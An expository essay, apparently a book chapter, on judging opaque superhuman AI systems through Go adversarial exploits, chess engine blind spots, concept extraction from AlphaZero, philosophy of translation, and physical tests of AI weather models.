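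Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should never beat either program. People can use the strategy more flexibly than the adversary does. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. Other people have since beaten several more programs in a similar way.

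The strategy looks bizarre, but people could learn it. The lesson was about a flaw in one kind of program, not how to play Go well.

### Three attempts at a defense

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the exploit was under way. The new version won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the new version.

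Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and the adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type of network caused the problem. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' results.

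| KataGo or similar program | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| No defense | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Trained on exploit positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on exploit positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks more difficult. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of games when the defended program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Each defense also worked well against the attacks it had been trained on, but none worked against every new attack. Most of the successful attacks used the same basic weakness with the stones arranged a little differently. Tseng and colleagues say people see only subtle differences between these versions and find them all about equally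 easy to defend against. But each version was partly a new problem for the programs. One adversary also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

A person who understands why a ring of stones is in danger can apply the idea to rings of any size. KataGo seems to have learned something narrower that works in nearly all ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only equally strong copies of itself may never encounter positions where what it learned fails. Language models are trained mostly on human text, so they may not share this weakness, but some kinds of situation also appear in their training much more often than others.

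### Drawn positions that Stockfish scores as wins

People can also find blind spots without training an adversary. The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a chess position in which White has more pieces but can't break through, while Black can move the king back and forth forever. Someone who has just learned the rules can see that this is a draw. Stockfish, which is rated about 800 points above the best human player in history, evaluates it as clearly winning for White.

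Stockfish searches many moves ahead, and every line it examines from this position still leaves White with extra pieces. It evaluates the position as a draw only when its search nears the point where the fifty-move rule applies, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A person reasons about the position as a whole and sees that nothing White does will change the result.

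The post adds that Leela does no better on these positions. However, one of Leela's newer networks, described earlier, did recognize a fortress, so the weakness may not be permanent. A reply to the post says that Stockfish's developers could probably fix the problem in Stockfish but have had little reason to. They test each proposed change in games between versions of the program, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't improved the results enough to justify more complicated code. Developers who choose forecasting systems by their average Brier score could also leave rare faults uncorrected, because fixing them would barely change the average.

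A consistency check might also miss this mistake. If White plays one recommended move, the position is still a fortress and Stockfish gives nearly the same wrong evaluation, so the two agree. An examiner would have to play on for dozens of moves before the contradiction appeared.

### Looking for a forecaster's blind spot

A strange forecast may be brilliant, like AlphaGo's most famous moves, or a blunder, like KataGo's. High average accuracy makes it more likely that a system's strange forecasts on ordinary questions are brilliant, but it is weak evidence about unusual questions. A system could fail badly on one question in a thousand and its tournament score would barely change, so researchers would have to search for such failures to find them.

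Contradictions are the easiest mistakes to search for. Paleka and colleagues suggest training an adversary to write groups of related questions that a forecaster is likely to answer inconsistently. Each group could be scored immediately with the sure-win measure, even if the events are decades away. Andrews and Sarkar found that one model's contradictions about share returns were three to four times as large for two, five and ten years ahead as for the next day.

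An examiner could use this to test the 7% forecast for the common cold without waiting until 2040. They could ask the system for the chance of meeting the first of its four requirements, then the chance of meeting the second if the first is met, and so on. If the answers were 40%, 50%, 50% and 40%, the chance of meeting all four would be 4%. If all four are necessary, the chance that colds fall by half can't be higher than 4%, so the 7% or at least one of the other answers must be wrong.

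KataGo's weakness was different because the program was confidently wrong and the game results showed it. To find a similar weakness in a forecaster, researchers would need questions with known answers, drawn from the past or from the replayable simulations that Lee and colleagues use. The adversary would look for a type of question on which the forecaster is very confident but often wrong. It would be sensible to start with the reasoning errors that Liptay and colleagues found, many of which involved whether leaders would do what they had said.

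Luck makes mistakes harder to identify in forecasting than in Go. If a perfect forecaster gives 99% to each of 10,000 events, about 100 of them won't happen, and an adversary could collect those 100 and present them as failures. The adversary should therefore have to describe the type of question first and then test the forecaster on new examples. Suppose the forecaster gives 99% to 50 new events of that type and ten of them don't happen. If 99% was the right probability for each event and the events are independent, the chance that ten or more wouldn't happen is less than one in a billion.

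Such a search would also be expensive. At the $8 that Alexander paid for the common-cold forecast, 10,000 questions would cost $80,000, although developers can run their own systems for less. Finding nothing would be only limited reassurance. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them.

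## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: strange moves, and whether experts can learn them

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Several of its moves baffled experts. One helped it win game two, and others came while it was losing game four.

### Move 37 and the loss in game four

Move 37 of game two was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge of the board. Go players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which is usually thought to give the opponent too much territory along the edge. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play this move.

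*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from people who were involved. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, says players were so shocked that they wondered if the operator had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague explaining the game to the others stopped talking for a moment, and the group spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says that players now consider the idea reasonable.

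In game four, Lee's move 78 impressed the commentators, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying the program's estimate of its winning chances was about 70% at move 79 and only "dived" at move 87. Reporters in Seoul thought some of AlphaGo's moves looked more like mistakes than strategies, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*.

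This time they were right. SmartGo's *Wishful thinking* explains why AlphaGo would make threats that any good player can answer. The program sampled many possible continuations and favored moves that led to wins more often. In a few of these continuations the opponent failed to answer the threat, so the threat seemed to improve AlphaGo's chances even though it made the position worse.

AlphaGo's good move, move 37, differed from its bad moves in game four in how well it withstood good replies. Lee found no reply that punished move 37, and professionals who studied the idea afterward adopted it, whereas he could easily answer the empty threats in game four. An observer couldn't have told the good move from the bad ones by how odd they looked. AlphaGo's confidence was also unreliable, since it still estimated its chance of winning at 70% just after Lee's move 78.

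The result of a single game can mislead too. Garlock (2016), *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that the American professional Michael Redmond reviewed game four carefully and became convinced that Lee's celebrated move 78 didn't work. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) agrees, saying that the later program KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. Lee's move looked brilliant, but it won the game only because AlphaGo answered it badly. Some moves remain hard to judge even after the result is known. Hassabis (2016), *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, says that an early AlphaGo move in game five looked like a mistake "but could have been a creative and effective new move".

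In poker, good and bad players can make the same strange bet. Libratus, a program that beat some of the world's best players in 2017, sometimes bet many times the amount already in the pot. Bad players do this for no reason, so many top professionals had long ignored the tactic. Noam Brown, who led the team that built Libratus, told an interviewer that such bets have become much more popular in high-stakes games since Libratus's win.

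### What professionals learned from the machines

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Go professionals got better after 2016. It used more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The professional's move scored 100 minus the gap between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo's move had a 52% chance of winning and the professional's had 49%, the professional's move scored 100 − (52 − 49) = 97.

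Shin and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences between players, this score changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The review *Computers and chess masters* (2024) describes a similar result from Choi and colleagues. In that study, the quality of moves began to rise after a free AI program came out in early 2017, and leveled off less than two years later, about two percentage points higher. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

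Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. The earlier this move came, the more novel it was considered. It had been coming later and later, as one would expect when the number of old games keeps growing, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. The quality of these moves also improved. Before 2016, they were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterward, they were only 0.09 points worse.

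Players could have achieved all this by memorizing the programs' openings. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% improved as well.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players got better at replying when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would have run out.
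- Novelty still rose when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, dated just before 2016. If players had been copying new ideas from programs, many of those ideas should no longer have counted as new.

These results make it unlikely that players only memorized whole openings, but they don't rule out subtler kinds of memorization. A player may have learned a program's second choice, which the first test would count as the player's own idea. Go openings also contain standard corner sequences, called joseki, so a position can be new as a whole even if the player has memorized what to do in each corner. The distinction between memorizing and understanding is also not entirely sharp, since much of a chess grandmaster's skill consists of recognizing patterns stored in memory.

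The review also describes a natural experiment, which gives better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Professionals play in tournaments without the programs' help, so at least some of the programs' ideas were teachable.

### How much changed

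Openings changed less than many players expected. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, classifying them mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level, and the main families of openings stayed the same. Players in the early twentieth century had changed the game far more without computers. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites this history as a warning against inferring lasting change from a short burst of novelty.

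This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because players can find many new and better continuations within a familiar opening. It also suggests that superhuman Go isn't as alien as move 37 made it seem. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, spent part of its 40 days of training rediscovering the joseki that people play, and then dropped some of them in favor of its own. Whether a move seems alien also depends partly on when the observer learned the game. Beheim says AlphaGo's style wasn't necessarily revolutionary to players in 2016 but would have been in 1916, and that players in feudal Japan would have found it totally alien.

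In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the board players leave unsettled. They added stones to a position at random and used KataGo to see which groups and contested areas changed hands together. Their measure, which they call tension, is high when a player can't settle one part of the board without affecting others. Professionals have played with more tension since 2016, closer to the level of strong programs. But the rise began after 2008, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. Human players also make errors more often as fights accumulate, which suggests that they have learned to enter complicated positions but still find them hard to handle.

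High tension isn't in itself a sign of skill. Beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produced the highest tension for most of the game.

### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

Professionals picked up these ideas by studying with the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract particular ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

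When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers. In one important layer, the list has 16,384 entries. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, meaning a set of weights, one for each number. To measure how strongly a position shows the idea, they multiply each number by its weight and add the results.

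They didn't know in advance which ideas to look for, so they used the program's own preferences. AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. If an idea explains the preference, the positions along the preferred line should score higher. In symbols, the weights v must satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's list of numbers on the preferred line and z⁻ is its list on a rejected one. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality points the other way.

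Suppose the lists had only three entries, (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) for the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so they pass. Many other weights would pass too, most by coincidence, so the researchers compared each preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points, and favored solutions with mostly zero weights. They searched only in positions where AlphaZero and a somewhat weaker version of it disagreed about the best move, because those were more likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

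Many of the resulting directions probably represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each idea. They collected positions that fit the idea and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful idea should improve the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

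The researchers next filtered the ideas for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the layer with 16,384 entries, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human positions in 7,857. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each idea from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's set always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas. An idea that passes is probably more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but the test can't show that no player has ever thought of it.

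### Teaching four grandmasters

The students were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, thanks them by name. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four ideas. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. The published results don't show which grandmaster got which score.

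| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing the examples | Solved afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more exposed square, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the defenses around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". He or she had solved none of the four puzzles for this idea beforehand and solved two of four afterward.

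Another idea was giving up a pawn to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one, rejecting the right pawn advance because Black could try to keep the extra pawn. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook Black uses to keep the pawn ends up badly placed.

Across the 13 ideas, results improved for eight, stayed level for three and got worse for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because with that mix of results it can't be much below 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, rather than about seven. It is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

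The grandmasters may also have improved without learning the particular ideas. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, they might have just looked harder for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely because grandmasters look for such moves anyway. A control group of grandmasters who studied examples of one idea and then took a test on another could have settled the question. The researchers had no such group, though they did compare their student networks with others trained on random positions.

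A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then played something else, so the scores may understate what they noticed. People sometimes understand a machine's idea and still decide against it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues that experienced players could probably improve their average results by copying an all-or-nothing opening from the program Diplodocus. Zijlstra still doesn't play the full opening, because it could throw away a game otherwise going well.

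The experiment is modest evidence that people can learn some of the knowledge encoded in a superhuman program. It can't show how much, because the researchers chose ideas that another network could learn from examples. The researchers also find it hard to say what the puzzles for a given idea have in common. If the grandmasters did learn the ideas, they learned them from examples, without anyone putting them into words. People might learn an AI forecaster's unexplained patterns in the same way.

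### When a probe finds no human idea

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six human chess ideas inside a transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to play without search. The ideas included control of the center and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. For each idea, the researchers trained probes to tell positions that illustrate it from positions that don't. Guessing would be right about half the time.

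In the early layers, the probes were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15 of 18, their accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representation of chess becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

But a low score can have other causes. The network may have discarded the information after using it, or may still hold it in a form that the probe can't read. The table shows the average accuracy of three kinds of probe over the six ideas. The Chess960 column covers a form of chess with shuffled starting positions for the pieces, but the researchers trained the probes for that column on ordinary chess.

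| Probe | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse direction, similar to Schut and colleagues' method | 82% | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 77% | 69% |
| Small neural network | 62% | 55% |

The small neural network had the most information, because it read the numbers for the whole position, while the other two probes read only the numbers the transformer uses to rate a move. It could have roughly matched logistic regression by ignoring the extra numbers. Since it did much worse, its low scores must reflect poor learning rather than what the transformer contains. The puzzle collection has only about 100 positions per theme, so the network had little to learn from. Lomasov and colleagues take the lower scores on Chess960 as a sign that the transformer relies on memorized patterns, but the scores could also be lower because the probes were trained only on ordinary positions.

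The high scores in the early layers also need checking, because these layers are close to the raw description of the board. A probe might be able to work out from that description alone whether a knight has an outpost. Jenner and colleagues ran their probes on a network with random parameters, which would help check this, but Lomasov and colleagues don't report doing so.

AlphaZero is also a counterexample. Using a similar method and the same puzzle collection, Schut and colleagues found that directions for human strategic themes passed about 90% of their tests in AlphaZero's late layers. The networks and tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a network can evidently play superhuman chess and still represent human concepts in its late layers. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* also reports that many human concepts can be read from the network, although it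 was trained without human games.

A failed probe therefore can't show that an idea is alien. Schut and colleagues had better evidence because they started from AlphaZero's own choices. They found directions that fit those choices, helped a weaker network play better, and matched AlphaZero's games more closely than human games.

### Could we recognize reasoning that we can't translate?

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the view that some people or other beings might have concepts so different from ours that we couldn't express their truths in our language. His argument implies that if a machine's reasoning matched no human idea and nobody could ever translate it, we would have no grounds for calling it reasoning.

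Davidson asks what would make something a set of concepts. One common answer is that concepts organize the world. Organizing a closet means arranging the things in it, so organizing the world must also involve picking out things in it, and we could try to find words for those things. Another answer is that a set of concepts fits the evidence. Davidson argues that this only means that the beliefs expressed in it are largely true. Alien concepts would then have to yield statements that are true but untranslatable.

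He thinks we can't make sense of that combination. We explain what it means for a foreign sentence to be true by giving its truth condition in our own words. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. If we can't translate a sentence, we can't say what it would mean for it to be true. Any evidence that we could never interpret some activity would equally be evidence that it wasn't language.

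Davidson treats partial failures of translation separately. To interpret a stranger, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true by our own standards. That assumption lets us identify disagreements, but there is no sharp line between having a different concept and having a different opinion.

One reply is that an AI forecaster's success can be evidence about its reasoning even if people can't translate that reasoning. A forecaster might write a page of unknown symbols before each answer and beat every human over thousands of questions. Researchers might then find that its accuracy collapses when they shuffle the symbols, and that a fresh copy of the system arrives at the same probability when given the original page without the question. They would have good evidence that the symbols carry information about the world and that the system uses it.

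A defender of Davidson could accept all this and still deny that the symbols are reasoning. Without reasoning, a thermometer carries information about the world, and an endgame database plays perfectly by looking up stored results. In reasoning, some steps support others, and it is hard to say that one step supports another without saying what the steps mean.

But the imagined forecaster is at least partly translatable. It takes questions in English and answers with probabilities for events we understand, so interpreters could start by changing one fact in a question and seeing which symbols change. Davidson's argument against complete failure of translation therefore doesn't settle this case, and his view of partial failure allows for a reasoner we understand only in places.

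The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a more general objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could never understand much of our science, so a philosopher among them would be wrong to use Davidson's argument to conclude that there are no truths beyond their understanding. Similarly, some other kind of mind may understand truths that we never could.

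Such people could still see that our eclipse predictions come true, and they would be right to rely on them. They would have much less reason to trust us on questions where they had never seen us tested.

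## Weather models: accurate forecasts with no reasons given

Weather services already use AI forecasts that come with no reasons. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies national weather services across Europe, put an AI model into regular operation. The model outputs numbers for wind, temperature, pressure and so on, with no explanation, so researchers have had to find other ways to check how such models work.

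### Equations or examples

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. The German model ICON does this in steps of 36 seconds when its boxes are about 20 kilometers wide. Such models use approximate formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the boxes. If a forecast goes wrong, scientists can in principle trace the error to particular equations, approximations or measurements.

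An AI weather model has no such equations. Pangu-Weather, one of the first to match the best conventional models, describes the atmosphere with about 70 million numbers, covering 13 levels and the surface on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. Its developers gave a neural network the state of the atmosphere at one time and had it predict the state 24 hours later:

x(t + 24 hours) = N(x(t)),

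where x is the list of numbers and N is the network. They adjusted the network to reduce its errors over 39 years of past weather. To forecast further ahead, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, models of this kind run on their own predictions. A ten-day forecast applies N ten times.

ECMWF runs its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) alongside its physics-based system. The February 2025 version of AIFS makes one forecast at a time. ECMWF replaced it after six months to correct a problem with its precipitation forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). In July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025), and it upgraded both versions in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive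 feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS outperforms the physics-based system on most variables, with errors 5 to 15% lower for forecasts from a few days to about two weeks ahead.

The single-forecast version was trained to minimize squared error, which favors blurred forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimeters of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. Forecasting 40 for one town and 0 for the other gives a total squared error of either 0 or 3,200, which averages 1,600. Forecasting 20 for both towns gives 800 every time. The second forecast scores better, although it describes weather that can't happen. ECMWF trained the 51-forecast version with a score that doesn't reward this blurring, so some of its forecasts can put the storm over one town and some over the other.

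AI weather models meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an unexplained judgement, because weather is fairly regular and each forecast is scored within days. But most of those scores come from ordinary weather rather than the unusual weather for which people most need forecasts.

### Disturbing the atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather in situations that were unlike its training data but where physicists know what should happen. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The model would have changed this average on its own, so they subtracted that change at every step to keep it steady. Then they added a local disturbance and followed its effects.

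They expected the effects to appear all over the globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented this. Instead, the disturbances spread gradually, much as theory predicts. In one experiment, they placed an area of low pressure at 40 degrees north, with no wind around it. Air should flow toward the low, and the Earth's rotation should turn it until it circles the low. After one hour, Pangu's wind blew inward at about 5 meters per second. After three hours it was twice as fast and had begun to turn, and after six hours it nearly followed the lines of equal pressure. This timing was reasonable, since a Foucault pendulum at that latitude takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn.

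The model also produced Atlantic hurricanes. Low-pressure areas weaker than about 5 hectopascals (0.5% of normal surface pressure) didn't intensify, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapor, a strong one decayed, as it should, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapor.

This is good evidence that Pangu learned more than a collection of past weather maps. The agreement was mostly qualitative, though, and Hakim and Masanam didn't run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

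### Small errors that stay small

Pangu failed a different test, which concerned the "butterfly effect." Physics-based simulations indicate that tiny errors in the starting state grow extremely fast, especially in thunderstorms, and spread until they spoil the whole forecast. This limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather, however good the measurements are.

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compared forecasts whose starting conditions differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in current measurements. In ICON, a physics-based model, the differences grew rapidly within hours. In Pangu, an AI model, the variance of the winds across the forecasts only tripled in three days, leaving it about 100,000 times too small. If Pangu were right, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

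With today's measurement uncertainty, however, differences between forecasts grew at similar rates in the two models. Pangu's wind forecasts were also slightly more accurate than ICON's, so ordinary scoring would not have revealed the problem.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six AI models for six signs of the butterfly effect, and none showed all six. GraphCast came closest on some of them. Its results implied that predictability ends after about 15 days, not far from ICON's 12 to 13. (Such a limit is an estimate of irreducible error, which nobody has for elections.) But the early error growth in GraphCast should have happened where it was raining, and it didn't. It seems to have come from rounding errors in the graphics processors that run the model. Two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, also showed fast growth,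 which disappeared completely when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors. A model can therefore give nearly the right answer to a physical question by accident, and it takes several related checks to detect this.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motions. The networks learn the average influence of those motions but not how they amplify errors. Forecasts from the version of Pangu with a 24-hour time step stay useful for 9.3 days. In the version with a 1-hour step, small errors grow more like they do in ICON, but forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days. The 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its mistakes have more chances to build up. But the researchers found the same trade-off in a simple artificial system, where networks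 trained on complete data behaved more like the system but forecast its large-scale behavior about seven times worse.

They also trained networks to predict the past. One remained useful for 6.5 days backward, compared with 9.1 days forward. Solving the equations backward fails badly because friction and mixing erase information about earlier states. A video plays equally well in both directions, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the networks learn weather as if it were a video. They think the networks don't, partly because of experiments like Hakim and Masanam's.

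Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms daily forecasts, since real measurement errors are far larger than the ones they tested. They consider the conventional models more reliable for research on how far ahead weather can be predicted.

### Forecasting a storm stronger than any in training

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn about the strongest cyclones from weaker ones. The researchers trained versions of FourCastNet on different selections of weather data from 1979 to 2015. From one selection, they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including almost all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For comparison, they made another selection by removing the same amount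 of data at random but keeping the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of the model on each selection and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

With Hurricane Lee in 2023, for example, almost all the comparison group's forecasts reached Category 5 strength. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first, then slowly recover to about Category 3. When researchers started these models from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they again forecast weakening. Nothing in their output indicated a problem, and they scored about as well as the comparison group on global weather and weaker cyclones.

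The training data still included winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but they didn't help, probably because different processes drive them. Models trained on strong Pacific tropical cyclones, but not strong Atlantic ones, had some success in the Atlantic. The network evidently needed examples of storms that work the same way, but not necessarily in the same place.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether wind and pressure near the center of each forecast storm were in balance, as physics requires. They weren't, even in the models trained on all the data, which forecast the storms' strength fairly well. So failing a physics test doesn't always mean a forecast is bad.

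### Breaking local records

Forecasters more often face weather that breaks a local record. Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts of record-breaking weather around the world. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that they found AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. It disputes that this is a general limit of AI, because the comparison used single forecasts, and training on squared error makes such forecasts understate extremes.

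Newer comparisons favor AI. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models that produce many forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based equivalent. On extreme heat over land, the AI models did better in every region and at every range studied, and missed fewer records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them, and also finds AI models more informative about extremes in most settings.

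These results are compatible with the cyclone test. A record temperature in Seattle may be normal for a summer day in Phoenix, so the training data can include similar heat from elsewhere. But Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones anywhere in the world from the training data. Learned systems may not always fail without similar examples, though. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a program that produced storms beyond the range of its training data, although it generates possible rainfall for one region and doesn't forecast the world's weather.

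### Which models pass

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Local disturbances develop realistically | Pangu-Weather passes |
| All six signs of the butterfly effect | Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast fail |
| Energy moves from small to large scales as expected | NeuralGCM passes; AIFS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 fail |
| Category 5 cyclones after training only on weak ones | FourCastNet fails |
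| Record-breaking heat | AI models that give many forecasts beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble |

The energy results come from *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). NeuralGCM, the model that passed, solves physical equations for large-scale motion and uses a neural network for the rest, but it still had too little energy at smaller scales. Chen and colleagues tested the first version of the AIFS ensemble, which ECMWF has since replaced. Like Selz and Craig, they used forecasts from a single starting date. Sun and colleagues expect other models to fail the cyclone test too, but checking would require retraining each one from scratch.

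The ranking also depends on which part of the physics is compared. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of 820 extreme events using 25 physical measures, such as how winds carry moisture into a region. For tropical cyclones, the model Aurora best reproduced the winds around the center, and GraphCast best reproduced the warm core. Two forecasts of the cyclone Meari had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 standard measures, but their scores for physical structure differed by 9.5 points out of 100.

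### Cyclones inside the network

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) studied the inner workings of GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks GraphCast's internal numbers into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They found features that match tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of very moist air), sea ice, and daily and seasonal cycles. Changing a feature made a forecast hurricane stronger or weaker, so the model evidently uses at least some of this information.

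*Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained without labels found features for European heatwaves and western Pacific cyclones in another model. In this respect, the models' internals are more recognizable to people than their lack of explanations suggests.

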